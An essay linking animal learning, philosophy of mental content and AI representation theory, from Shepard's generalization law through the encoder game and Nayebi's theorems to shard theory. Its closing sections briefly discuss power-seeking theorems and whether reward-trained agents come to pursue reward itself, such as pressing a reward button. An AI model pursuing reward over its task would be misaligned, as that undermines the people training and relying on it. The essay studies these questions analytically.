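Psychologists studied how animals treat different stimuli alike long before anyone could record every activation in a neural network. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about what an animal's internal state represents when several kinds of object trigger it. Both literatures describe something like merging, but most of their evidence is behavioural, so it seldom shows whether two stimuli share a representation, a value or only a response.

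### Stimulus generalization

An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus usually responds to similar ones too, though less often. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, reported that the probability of responding falls roughly exponentially with distance:

g(d) = e^(−kd)

Here d is the distance between the two stimuli in a "psychological space" and k sets how steeply responding falls with distance. With k = 1, a bird that always eats one kind of berry would eat a berry at distance 1 from it about 37% of the time, at distance 2 about 14% and at distance 3 about 5%. Shepard inferred the distances from the responses themselves, but his method assumes only that responding falls as distance grows, so the exponential shape is a finding and not an assumption.

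He derived the shape from what an ideal learner should conclude after one success. Suppose berries vary along a line and the edible ones occupy an unknown stretch of it. If the stretch has length s and includes the berry already eaten, the probability that it also includes a berry at distance d is 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s. Before the first berry, the possible lengths follow the distribution μe^(−μs), which assumes nothing except an average length. A long stretch is more likely than a short one to include the first berry, so eating it safely changes the distribution to μ²se^(−μs). Averaging this probability over the new distribution gives e^(−μd).

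Shepard and Kannappan's *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* models generalization with a network that has 20 input units, one per stimulus. Each input activates a cone of hidden units, and the higher units respond to wider ranges of inputs, but more weakly. Rewarding a response to stimulus 10 strengthens the connections from every unit that stimulus 10 activates. Neighbouring stimuli activate some of the same units, so they also produce the response, but more weakly. In the simulation, the response fell exponentially with distance from stimulus 10. After further training that rewarded the response to stimulus 12 but not to stimulus 9, the response dropped sharply between 9 and 10.

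All 20 stimuli produce different patterns of activity in this network, so none of them merge, and partial overlap between the patterns is enough for generalization. Animals also often generalize between stimuli that they represent differently. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* found exponential gradients for both the distance and the direction of a landmark, and describes generalization as responding to stimuli that are "similar but recognizably different". An animal that responds to two colours alike may quickly learn to respond to only one of them once responses to the other are no longer rewarded.

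Overlap can also produce a curved gradient when stimuli differ in separate features. Gluck (1991), in *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning*, obtained an approximately exponential gradient from a network with units for single features and for pairs of features. John Pearce's 1987 model of conditioning gives each whole combination of stimuli its own representation, and computes the similarity of two combinations from what they have in common:

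similarity = (common part / all of A) × (common part / all of B)

Both ideas apply easily to the eight-stimulus task, where each stimulus has a colour, a shape and a wall pattern. The table shows how strongly an agent would respond after training on one stimulus alone.

| Features shared with the trained stimulus | Units for features only | Units for features and pairs | Pearce's similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
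| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pearce's model also predicts a value for the untrained red ring. If we ignore the walls and suppose colour is twice as intense as shape, the red ring's similarity is (2/3)² = 0.44 to the red cross, which has a reward of 1, and (1/3)² = 0.11 to the blue ring, which has a reward of −1. The predicted value is 0.44 − 0.11 = 0.33. The linear network described earlier gives 0.6. Both values are positive, so the agent should touch the ring under either model.

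These laws transfer poorly to deep networks in one respect: they take the distances between stimuli as given, whereas training a network changes them. Feather and colleagues' metamers show that pixel distances are no substitute. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* points out that Shepard's original law covers only generalization from one stimulus to one other in a continuous space, and extends the theory beyond that case.

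### Acquired equivalence

Similarity can also come from experience. In 1989, Robert Honey and Geoffrey Hall trained rats with sounds, some of which signalled food. They then paired one sound with a shock and measured the rats' fear of another. Fear spread more readily between sounds that had earlier shared an outcome than between sounds that had not, even though the physical differences were the same. This effect is called *acquired equivalence*. Related experiments have shown that stimuli with a shared outcome can be harder to tell apart in later training.

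Pigeons show the effect with arbitrary stimuli. In an experiment described in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, pigeons learned to choose a circle after seeing either a red light or a vertical line, and a dot after either a green light or a horizontal line. The experimenters then taught them to choose a blue light after the red light. Without further training, they also tended to choose the blue light after the vertical line. The paper suggests that the red light and the vertical line had come to be "similarly represented".

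*Mediated configural learning in rats* discusses a 1991 experiment by Honey and Hall in which rats tasted two mixtures of flavours, AC and XC. They then tasted X alone, followed by a drug that causes sickness, and afterwards rejected A. Perhaps the rats had merged A and X, much as words with interchangeable roles are merged. But a chain of associations could produce the same behaviour even if A and X remained distinct. X might have reminded the rats of C while they were ill, so that C became linked to sickness, and A might later have reminded them of C.

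A more complex experiment rules out the simplest version of this explanation. *Diminished acquired equivalence yet good discrimination performance in older participants* describes how Honey and Jasper Ward-Robinson trained rats in four differently decorated boxes. In boxes A and C, a tone signalled food and a clicker signalled nothing. In B and D, the clicker signalled food and the tone signalled nothing. Food therefore came equally often in each box and with each sound, so A and C couldn't become alike merely by both reminding a rat of food. They were alike only in how they determined what each sound meant. The rats learned the task, and a further stage of training gave results that the theories of Pearce and Rescorla did not predict. Those theories explain the discrimination with eight separate representations, one for each pairing of box and sound, which gives no obvious reason for A to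 be grouped with C.

The gradient argument does supply a reason. If a network has an adjustable embedding for each box, training pulls the embeddings of A and C together because they have the same contexts and targets. This is probably the closest match between an animal experiment and the network case. But even here, the rats' behaviour doesn't show that A and C produce the same activity anywhere in the brain, and a rat could still tell the decorations apart.

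What someone learns about one thing can transfer to another, even when the two are easy to tell apart. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* gives the example of a child who hears that some dogs bite and becomes more careful around dogs. The child applies what they learn about either the word or the animal to both, without mistaking one for the other.

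Physical resemblance also seems to matter, at least for people. In *Generalization and False Memory in an Acquired Equivalence Paradigm*, participants learned that two faces went with the same scene, and that one of the faces also went with a second scene. They then guessed which scene went with the other face. When the two faces resembled each other because they shared a "parent" face, participants chose the second scene 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. When the faces were unrelated, they chose it 44% of the time, which did not differ reliably from chance. A shared outcome was therefore not enough to make participants generalize in that experiment, whereas separate embeddings in a network can merge from any starting point if training pulls them to the same minimum.

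#### Equivalence classes

Murray Sidman developed a stricter behavioural test in the 1970s and 1980s. He taught people to match some pairs of stimuli, such as spoken words with pictures and spoken words with printed words, then tested them on pairs he had not taught. Stimuli form an equivalence class if the learner can match each one to itself, reverse every trained match, and combine matches, for example by matching a printed word to a picture after learning to match both with the same spoken word.

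A relation needs exactly these three properties to divide stimuli into separate cells. Similarity by closeness doesn't guarantee the third, transitivity, so Sidman's classes are a better model of a partition than generalization gradients are. But these classes group stimuli that go together, even if they don't look alike. Someone who passes all three tests still sees that a printed word looks nothing like a dog. Pigeons that show acquired equivalence also often fail to reverse matches, so the transfer of later learning from one stimulus to another is a weaker property than membership in the same Sidman class.

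#### Categorical perception

In *categorical perception*, people distinguish two stimuli more easily if a category boundary lies between them. The syllables "ba" and "pa" differ mainly in the delay between the lips opening and the voice starting. English speakers typically hear "ba" when the delay is below about 25 milliseconds and "pa" when it is longer. They find it hard to tell a delay of 0 milliseconds from one of 20, and much easier to tell 20 from 40, although both pairs differ by 20 milliseconds.

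This resembles neural collapse, in which the representations of images in the same class move together while the classes stay apart. Shepard and Kannappan produced a milder version in their network. They let the connections into the hidden units change and trained ten responses in turn, for 400 rounds each, rewarding only stimuli 10 to 14. When they then trained a new response to stimulus 10 alone, the response dropped more steeply where the old boundaries had been. The network's representations changed much more slowly than it learned the responses.

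Sensitive tests show that people retain some differences within a category, so they are less like a collapsed network than early descriptions of categorical perception suggested. A listener may also compare the remembered labels of two sounds rather than the sounds themselves, in which case the merging would be in a readout. The boundary between categories does not always come from learning them. In 1975, Patricia Kuhl and James Miller found that chinchillas trained on clear examples of "da" and "ta" placed the boundary close to where English speakers do, so the mammalian ear probably supplies part of it.

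### Blocking

Acquired equivalence concerns stimuli that have the same consequences. When two cues appear together before a reward, an animal may learn about only one of them. Leon Kamin reported this effect, called *blocking*, in the late 1960s. Rats first learned that a noise predicted a shock. When the noise and a light later preceded the shock together, the rats learned little about the light.

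In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking with a rule in which surprise drives learning:

ΔV = αβ(r − ΣV)

V is the strength of one cue's prediction, r is the size of the outcome (textbooks usually write λ), ΣV is the sum of V over all cues present, and α and β set the speed of learning. Suppose αβ = 0.3 and r = 1. After ten trials with the noise alone, the noise's V is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.972. On the first trial with the light added, the surprise is only 0.028, so each cue gains 0.3 × 0.028 = 0.0084. However long training continues, the light's V can't rise above 0.014.

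| Trials with the noise alone | Noise before the light appears | Noise at the end | Light at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.755 | 0.245 |
| 10 | 0.972 | 0.986 | 0.014 |

For a readout that sums its inputs, this rule is the same as the gradient step that trains the Atari network. Learning in Shepard and Kannappan's network also slows as the response approaches 1, because the change in a weight after a reward is proportional to 1 minus the current response. In the eight-stimulus task, an agent that had first learned to touch anything red would have little error left to drive learning about crosses. Later experiments have looked for such effects in trained agents' preferences.

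Blocking can make two stimuli almost equal in predicted value without making them look the same to the animal. After ten trials with the noise alone, the noise and the noise with the light predict almost the same outcome, but nothing in the learning rule stops the rat from seeing the light. The rule treats representations as fixed and changes only the weights on them. A deep network can change both, so its encoder may also fail to develop a feature that no longer reduces the error.

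Over long training, weight decay could undo blocking and leave both weights near 0.5. Once the noise and light always appear together, the error depends only on the sum of their weights, so only weight decay shrinks the difference between the two weights. If it removes 0.1% of that difference at each step, half is left after about 700 steps.

The rule also doesn't fit the animal evidence neatly. In 2016 Elisa Maes and colleagues reported 15 failed attempts to obtain blocking in rodents, so the effect seems to depend on conditions that the rule leaves out. With only one strength per cue, the rule also can't solve Honey and Ward-Robinson's task, where every box and every sound went with food half the time. It needs extra units for combinations of cues.

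### The frog and the pellet

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. These are usually flies, but Bergman (2021) notes in *Should the Teleosemanticist Be Afraid of Semantic Indeterminacy?* that a stray BB gun pellet might set off the same inner state. If a state means whatever causes it, this one means "fly or pellet", and a frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, and it affects any attempt to explain meaning by causes alone. The colour partition of the eight stimuli raises the same problem, because the red ring shares a cell with the red cross. An agent that touches the red ring has classified it correctly if the cell stands for red objects, but has made an error if the cell stands for crosses.

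Jerry Fodor, who gave the problem its best-known form, answered with *asymmetric dependence*. A state means "fly" if pellets cause it only because flies do. Breaking the link from flies to the state would then break the link from pellets, but not the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out a difficulty with things nobody can tell apart, such as jadeite and nephrite before chemists could distinguish them. Breaking either link would break the other, so the dependence runs both ways and the state can mean neither mineral. Stimuli that merge in perception are of this kind. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa add that a microelectrode could cause a brain state independently of flies, as an experimenter can in a network by writing activations directly into it. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* objects more generally that Fodor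 must show that the dependence exists in actual cases, not just stipulate cases that meet his conditions.

Fred Dretske's first answer was that a state acquires its meaning during learning. If a teacher shows only dogs until the learner has a reliable "dog" state, it is a mistake when a fox later triggers that state. Fodor objected that learning has no clear end, but this has little force against a network whose weights are frozen. His other objection applies even then: a fox shown just before learning ended would also have triggered the state, so the learner might equally have learned "dog or fox". Similarly, training on red crosses and blue rings does not determine how a red ring should be classified.

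Dretske later proposed that a state means what it has the function of indicating. He considered bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which lead them down to mud without oxygen. The magnets could have the function of indicating the mud or of indicating magnetic north, and a bar magnet deceives the bacteria only if the function is to indicate the mud. Dretske therefore required an animal to be able to keep learning new ways of detecting the same thing, so that its state could not instead mean a fixed list of nearer signals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Barry Loewer replied that the list is complete once the animal dies and stops learning. The same objection applies to a network, whose list is complete when training stops.

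Ruth Millikan looks instead at the system that uses the state. The frog's prey-catching system survived natural selection because there was often food where the frog snapped, so the state means "frog food" and is in error when a pellet triggers it. Paul Pietroski objected with imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation makes some kimu see red and enjoy it, so they climb a hill each morning to look at red things. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's state means that there are no snorf nearby. Yet a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag, and might not recognise a snorf. Millikan accepts this consequence. For an agent trained by reward, her approach makes the state stand for whatever caused touching to be rewarded, even if the agent will also pursue red objects that bring no reward.

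Karen Neander holds that a perceptual state can only mean something the perceptual system responds to. A frog's eye responds to size, darkness and movement, but it has never responded to nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected it for responding to that. The state therefore means "something small, dark and moving", and the frog makes no error when it responds this way to a pellet. Mistakes are still possible, since frogs with certain brain damage snap at an experimenter's hand or their own limbs. The 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports Todd Ganson's objection that people seem to see how far away things are by using cues that are only statistically related to distance, which Neander's theory has trouble allowing.

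Neander's theory fits network research best, because experimenters can measure what an encoder responds to. If an encoder responds to colour and ignores shape, its state can't mean "cross", however often crosses led to reward. But the theory doesn't always narrow the meaning to a single feature. An encoder may have learned in training to respond to both colour and shape, because both predicted the reward equally well.

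Some philosophers accept that the frog's state has no single precise meaning. Bergman compares this indeterminacy to ordinary vagueness and argues that it need not spread to human beliefs. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, by contrast, says the problem's importance is hard to exaggerate, because it has led many people to doubt that any theory of this kind can succeed. Indeterminacy seems the right answer for the eight stimuli, since training never separated colour from shape.

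Dretske's, Millikan's and Neander's theories all make meaning depend on history. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact copy of himself formed by a chance collision of particles. On the standard versions of these theories, Swampman's brain states mean nothing, although he behaves just as Davidson would. A network whose weights matched a trained network's by accident would likewise have the same partition and choose the same actions. A theory of meaning can help us decide whether touching the red ring is a mistake, but we need only the weights and the stimulus to predict whether the agent will touch it.

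### Supernormal stimuli

Some artificial objects, which ethologists call *supernormal stimuli*, trigger an animal's response more strongly than the natural ones do. Niko Tinbergen found that herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Oystercatchers will try to sit on an egg far too large for them rather than on their own.

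A linear readout behaves the same way. If it has learned a value of 0.5 per unit of redness from objects with redness between 0 and 2, it gives an object with redness 6 a value of 3, three times the highest value it gave in training. Normalization can prevent this only if all the features are stronger by the same factor.

Supernormal stimuli are almost the opposite of merged ones, because the chick prefers the rod to the head and so must respond to some difference between them. A metamer produces the same activations as a natural stimulus, whereas a supernormal stimulus produces stronger ones on the features that drive the response. The comparison helps predict what an agent will choose outside its training range, but the biological cases mostly involve responses that evolution shaped, with little individual learning.

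### Bleggs and rubes

These examples all concern how far a response to a stimulus extends. An agent can also use a category to infer features it hasn't observed. In *Neural Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a factory that sorts two kinds of object. Bleggs are usually blue, egg-shaped and furry, glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Rubes are usually red, cube-shaped and smooth, don't glow and contain palladium.

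One network could link every feature directly to every other, which takes 10 links for five features and 4,950 for a hundred. If the input is a furry, reddish-purple egg, activity passes between the features until the network settles on predicting a glow and vanadium. This may take a long time, and the same evidence can count twice as it circulates. Yudkowsky's alternative connects each feature to a central node, so a hundred features need only 100 links. The observed features activate the node, which then predicts the rest in one step.

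The central node acts like a cell in a partition. Once it has classified an object as a blegg, it makes the same predictions whichever features led to that classification, so it loses exceptions. Suppose red objects never glow, but red furry objects are otherwise typical bleggs. Direct links can represent this with a strong negative connection between red and glowing, but the central node will predict that a red, furry egg glows. Neither design can represent, without extra nodes, that blue or round alone indicates vanadium but the two together indicate palladium. Honey and Ward-Robinson's rats had to learn combinations of this kind.

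The central node is too simple a picture of real networks. Commenters on the essay point out that its assumptions about brains and artificial networks are dated, and that direct links can exist alongside something like a central node. In a modern network, the "node" could also be a direction in activation space rather than a single unit.

The right boundary between bleggs and rubes also depends on what the category is for. A follow-up essay, *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, considers a blue, furry egg that glows but contains palladium. "Is it a blegg?" may mean "Which bin does it belong in?" or "Will it glow in the dark?" The object belongs with the rubes if the bins separate metals, but with the bleggs if the purpose is to find a light. An agent rewarded only for sorting metals could merge it with the red cubes that don't glow without losing any reward, but would then be unable to tell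 them apart if the reward later depended on light.

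## How goals and partitions constrain each other

An agent that sorts metals and an agent that looks for a light need different categories, so an agent's goal affects which stimuli it should merge. Merging also limits the goals an agent can have, because the agent can't act on a difference that its internal state doesn't reflect.

### The encoder game

*Natural Abstraction* (2023) studies how goals affect partitions in a simple game. The world is in one of a finite number of states, all equally likely. An encoder φ receives the state x and sends one signal from a limited set. A policy π receives only the signal and chooses an action a. The agent then gets a utility U(x, a), a number that measures how good the action is in that state. The value of an encoder is the average utility that the best policy can achieve with its signals:

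V(φ) = max_π E[U(x, π(φ(x)))]

where E is the average over states. States that produce the same signal form a cell. Renaming the signals doesn't affect the value, so only the partition matters.

The game is trivial if there are as many signals as states or as many signals as actions, because the encoder can then give every state its own signal or indicate the best action. With fewer signals, each extra one raises the value of the best encoder until the agent can act optimally in every state. This is true even when partial information looks useless. Suppose a safe has a five-bit code and explodes if the agent enters the wrong one. Knowing four of the bits doesn't make an attempt worthwhile. But an encoder with two signals can use one to mean "the code is 00000" and the other to mean "leave it alone", and the agent will then open the safe one time in 32.

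Any partition is the best one for some goal, provided there are at least as many actions as cells. One such goal assigns each cell its own action, which yields a reward of 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere. An agent with this partition always gets a reward of 1, and an agent that merges states from different cells gets less. There are 4,140 ways to divide the eight stimuli of the running example into cells, and each is the best partition for some goal. So we can't infer anything about an agent's partition from the fact that it has a goal unless we know what the goal is.

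In the running example, the agent can only touch an object or leave it, so two signals are enough for any single goal. Two can be too few when one encoder has to serve several goals. Suppose all eight stimuli are equally common. Under a colour goal, touching a red object earns 1 and touching a blue one earns −1. Under a shape goal, touching a cross earns 1 and touching a ring earns −1. The readout receives the current goal as input, but the encoder doesn't.

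| Cells | Average reward, colour goal | Average reward, shape goal |
|---|---|---|
| All stimuli together | 0 | 0 |
| Red; blue | 0.5 | 0 |
| Crosses; rings | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red crosses; everything else | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Red crosses; red rings; all blue objects | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red crosses; red rings; blue crosses; blue rings | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Any two of the four kinds of object differ in colour or shape, so the agent needs four cells to do as well as possible under both goals. If each goal applies half the time, no two-cell partition averages more than 0.25 and no three-cell partition more than 0.375. The cells don't need to record the wall pattern.

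An agent with more signals may also need an entirely different partition, even if its goal stays the same. Suppose twelve boxes come in three sizes and four colours, one box for each combination. The agent can name either the size of a box, which earns 4 if correct, or its colour, which earns 5. With three signals, it should encode the size and earn 4 every time, because it could name the colour correctly only three times out of four, for an average of 3.75. With four signals, it should encode the colour and earn 5. Size and colour are independent here, so the two partitions have no information in common.

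### Finer partitions and the Blackwell order

An agent can ignore a distinction that it doesn't need, so splitting a cell never lowers an encoder's value under the best policy. This is a special case of a theorem that David Blackwell proved in the 1950s. Encoder A is at least as good as encoder B for every utility function exactly when B is a *garbling* of A, meaning that someone could produce B's signals from A's without checking the state again. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* adds the equivalent condition that A lowers expected uncertainty at least as much as B does on every concave measure of uncertainty.

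For one half of the theorem, suppose the second encoder is a garbling of the first. An agent with the first encoder can then garble the signals itself and copy any policy that the second allows. For the other half, suppose the second encoder isn't a garbling of the first. Then it allows some pattern of states and actions that the first can't produce, and there is a utility function that rewards this pattern.

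Garbling can be random. If a colour signal is wrong 10% of the time, the average reward under the colour goal drops from 0.5 to 0.4, because the agent touches 90% of the red objects and 10% of the blue ones. Without randomness, garbling means merging cells. The theorem therefore ranks one partition above another only if the first splits the cells of the second, so it doesn't rank the colour and shape partitions against each other. A partition that carries more bits can also be less useful for a given goal. A partition by shape and wall carries two bits about the stimulus and the colour partition carries only one, but an agent with the colour goal gains nothing from the two bits.

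Blackwell's ordering gives no reason to merge stimuli, since keeping them all distinct is at least as good as any other partition. Reasons to merge come from limited capacity or from training pressures such as weight decay. They also depend on what the agent's goals can be about. If no possible goal concerns the walls, the four-cell partition by colour and shape is as good as all eight cells for every goal. More generally, an agent can merge two stimuli without loss if they give the same probabilities for everything its goals could concern. The criteria for merging states in a Markov decision process apply the same idea to tasks with several steps.

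### The natural abstraction hypothesis

According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, a wide variety of agents will learn to use the same concepts, even though their goals differ. If each goal called for its own partition, we might instead expect people, other animals and AI systems to have few concepts in common. In AXRP's interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), the alignment researcher most closely associated with the hypothesis treats natural abstractions as a way to understand agency in general. If the hypothesis is true, an AI system's partition might already have a cell for whatever a person wants the system to care about.

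The main argument that agents with different goals can form similar representations is that most of the detail in a physical object has almost no effect far away. The exact angle of each leaf on a tree hardly matters to anyone a hundred metres off, while the tree's height and species help to predict its shade, its fruit and how long it will stand. Agents that want shade and agents that want fruit can therefore use much the same summary. The argument is stronger for trees than for justice, because any agent that studies trees meets the same regularities, while human ideas of justice probably depend partly on social instincts that another kind of agent might not have.

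The hypothesis also has some empirical support. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) cites studies in which artificial networks came to resemble brain areas for vision, hearing, memory and language as the tasks they learned became more general. But a network can resemble a brain area overall and still differ from it in many of the stimuli it merges. Feather and colleagues' metamers, which one network treats as a familiar object but people see as noise, are evidence against any version of the hypothesis that requires the partitions to match exactly.

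In the basic encoder game, every partition suits some goal and the only general preference is for finer partitions, so the game offers little support for agreement. Agreement requires a shared world in which actions lead to outcomes and utility depends only on the outcome. To adapt an example from *Natural Abstraction*, suppose a machine displays one of four shapes in one of five colours. Each prize has one button for each shape and one for each colour. Pressing a button that matches the display delivers its prize, except that shape buttons fail 1% of the time.

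With four signals, an agent that encodes the shape gets its favourite prize 99% of the time, while one that encodes the colour as well as it can gets it 80% of the time. With five signals, an agent that encodes the colour always gets its favourite prize. Whichever prize they want, all agents with four signals should therefore use the shape partition and all agents with five should use the colour partition, so agents of different capacity have unrelated concepts.

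In another world, every goal calls for the same partition at four signals, different goals call for different partitions from five to thirteen, and all goals call for the same one again at fourteen. The larger partitions all subdivide the four-cell partition and add little utility. This is closer to what the hypothesis needs, because agents penalized for each extra signal would end up with the same or similar concepts. However, these worlds were designed to produce agreement, so they show that convergence is possible but not how often real environments have the necessary structure.

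The game does establish the weaker claim that some partitions are better than others for most goals. If we choose goals at random without favouring any outcome, encoders that let the agent bring about a wider range of outcomes have a higher value on average. This is related to theorems about power-seeking, which show that many goals give an agent reason to keep its options open. The result is much too weak to show that an AI system would share any particular human concept.

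A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the game leaves out the main argument for it. The states have no parts, distances or history, so the game has no information at a distance. Limiting the number of signals may also be the wrong way to model capacity. A person can know that trees of one species share a genetic design, and reason from that fact, without knowing the DNA sequence. A small agent could then use the same concept as a large one, even though only the large one could store everything the concept covers. Both replies are reasonable and explain why the game can't refute the hypothesis, but neither is evidence for it.

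### What competence requires

Nayebi's theorems concern which distinctions an agent must make to perform well. Each test specifies a sequence of actions and a possible result, such as walking to a door and finding that it opens. The agent bets for or against the result before the actions are taken. Its *regret* is how far its success rate falls below the best possible rate, as a fraction of that best rate.

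The key-and-door grid world shows how merging causes regret. Suppose two histories end with the same stimulus, but the door is 90% likely to open after the first, because the agent has the key, and only 10% likely after the second. If the agent's memory is also the same after both, it must have the same probability b of betting that the door will open. It bets wrongly with probability 1 − b after the first history and b after the second, which averages one half whatever b is. A wrong bet cuts the success rate from 0.9 to 0.1, a relative loss of 8/9, so the average regret is 4/9.

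In general, let q be the chance that a randomly drawn pair of histories shares a memory state and a randomly drawn test calls for opposite bets, each of which would win with probability at least ½ + γ. Nayebi proves that

average regret ≥ (q/2) × 4γ/(1 + 2γ)

With γ = 0.4, an agent whose average regret is 0.01 can have harmful merges of this kind in at most 2.25% of draws. The proof assumes that the policy depends on the history only through the memory, so the theorem applies to everything the agent can use, not to a single layer. The proof doesn't require an optimal agent or a deterministic policy.

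The bound restricts merging two histories only when the better bet differs between them. If the door opens 90% of the time after one history and 70% after another, the agent should bet that it opens in both cases, so merging them doesn't make its bets worse. Merging would make them worse if the agent could choose between betting on the door and entering a lottery that it wins 80% of the time, because it should then choose the door after the first history and the lottery after the second. If an agent has no regret on ten such comparisons with evenly spaced lotteries, the original probabilities can be estimated from its choices with an average squared error of at most 0.0025.

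A competent agent must make the distinctions that its tested goals require, but it doesn't have to make any others. Training in the eight-stimulus task never tests red rings or blue crosses, so the agent can score perfectly whichever group it puts them in.

Nayebi also derives a convergence result. Two agents whose regret approaches zero on the same tests must have the same partition, apart from the names of the cells, if two conditions hold. The tests must cover every relevant pair of histories, and both agents must be *minimal*, which means that they merge histories whenever the confident bets allow it. Minimality is a strong assumption. An agent that remembers every history in full also has no regret, but its partition is much finer than a minimal agent's. Nayebi's blog post of the same title states the convergence result without requiring minimality, which makes the claim too strong.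 Good performance alone doesn't push agents towards minimality, though training may well do so.

### From partition to goal

The influence of partitions on goals follows from a short argument:

1. An agent's choices depend only on its internal state, apart from random noise that has nothing to do with the stimulus.
2. Merged stimuli produce the same internal state.
3. A learned goal favours one stimulus over another only if the agent chooses differently in response to them.

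Therefore no learned goal can favour one merged stimulus over another.

The first premise is true of any program, provided the internal state includes everything the program can use. The third is true because we define a learned goal as an outcome or feature that the agent's choices consistently favour.

A preference between two objects usually appears when both are present, so the stimulus is the whole scene. An agent that is unable to favour crosses over rings must merge a scene that has a red cross on the left and a red ring on the right with the scene that has their positions swapped. It could still have a preference about position, such as always going left.

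An agent's partition rules out some goals but doesn't determine which goal the agent has. An agent that keeps all eight stimuli distinct has 2⁸ = 256 possible ways to assign "touch" or "leave" to them. An agent with only a red cell and a blue cell has four: touch red objects, touch blue objects, touch everything or touch nothing. The colour partition excludes any goal that depends on shape, but we would need the readout's weights to tell which of the four policies the agent has.

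#### A difference that survives elsewhere

The second premise fails when two stimuli merge at one layer but the difference between them reaches the readout by another route, such as a connection that skips the layer. Taken strictly, the premise almost always fails in language models, because Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that different prompts almost never produce exactly the same last-token state. Even if two prompts did match at one token, the difference could still reach later tokens from other positions.

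A weaker version of the argument still works when representations are close and the readout doesn't amplify the gap. The two patterns described earlier are 0.04 apart, and their outputs could differ by at most 0.04 or by as much as 2, depending on the readout's weights. If the agent turns an output s into a probability of touching, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), a gap of 0.04 changes that probability by at most 0.01, whereas a gap of 2 can change it by 0.46. An agent that always takes the action with the highest score could change its choice because of an even smaller gap. Showing that an agent can't favour one stimulus over another therefore requires checking every route to the choice and how strongly each amplifies small differences.

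#### A cell that later splits

Further training can separate stimuli that were once merged, and the earlier goal doesn't determine which part the agent will then favour. Suppose an agent represents red crosses and red rings alike, as (1, 0), and a linear readout gives both a value of 1. Training on another task then moves crosses to (1, s) and rings to (1, −s). The readout's weights haven't changed, so both still have a value of 1. If touching rings now earns nothing, and training adjusts only the readout and uses only rings, their value drops to 0 and the value of crosses ends up at

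2s²/(1 + s²)

The crosses keep their full value of 1 when s = 1, but their value falls to 0.4 when s = 0.5 and to about 0.02 when s = 0.1. With a slight split, the agent places almost no value on either object, whereas a wide split leaves it with a goal about crosses. If crosses had been the unrewarded objects, the same formula would give the value of rings.

It makes little sense to ask whether the agent's goal before the split was about crosses or rings. This is a case of the disjunction problem, which philosophers raise about the frog and the pellet. The indistinguishability argument therefore applies to an agent with fixed weights and doesn't predict what the agent will favour after it learns more.

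#### Merging only in valuation

An agent that merges two stimuli in perception has no preference between them. An agent that merges them only in valuation is also indifferent, even though its internal states for the two stimuli differ. Indifference therefore doesn't imply that an agent merges the stimuli in perception.

Two agents that are equally indifferent to a wall pattern may differ greatly in how easily they could come to care about it. If an agent's encoder has lost the pattern, the agent can't acquire a preference about it until the encoder changes. If only the readout ignores the pattern, a small change in the readout's weights is enough. In a language model, a change in the prompt might even make the pattern affect behavior without further training.

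### What values attach to

The argument limits what a goal can favour, but an agent usually represents many things it could favour, and reward has to connect some of them to its choices. *Shard theory*, a research programme that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started in 2022, is one account of how this happens. A *shard* is a group of learned tendencies that grew stronger because they led to reward, and that become active in situations like those where the agent learned them. For example, a baby who finds the taste of juice rewarding becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to the juice.

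According to shard theory, most of these tendencies concern concepts in the agent's *world model*, its picture of how things are and what will happen next. The baby comes to want juice, and not only a sweet sensation, because its world model already has a concept of juice when the reward arrives. Reward strengthens the connection between the active concept and the action. If this is right, the way the agent partitions stimuli at the time of the reward limits what it can come to value. A baby that doesn't distinguish apple juice from pear juice can't yet come to prefer one.

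*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* tentatively accepts the theory's claim that people learn most of their complex values during their lives, since they value things, such as photographs of their past, that didn't exist when the human brain evolved. It also agrees that predicting an agent's behaviour requires looking at the whole training process, including the starting weights and the order of experiences, not just the reward function. But it considers the definition of a shard so broad that it's hard to derive testable predictions about reinforcement-learning agents. There is also no agreed procedure for finding shards in a network, which makes the theory difficult to refute.

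Critics have also pointed out that many human traits and biases are partly heritable, which suggests that genes shape values more directly than shard theory allows. Turner replies that a trait can be heritable without genes specifying it. Mathematical ability is heritable, for example, but evolution can hardly have built in algebra, so genes may act through general settings of the learning process. This answers the objection in principle but doesn't show how much of human value formation works this way. Even if the theory is wrong about people, it could still be useful for AI systems, because artificial networks lack many of the brain's built-in mechanisms.

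#### Reward and the task

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) applies similar reasoning to reward itself. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He argues that agents trained by policy-gradient methods probably won't become reward optimizers. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes that were active at the time, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button changes its weights, but its training has given it no reason to press the button.

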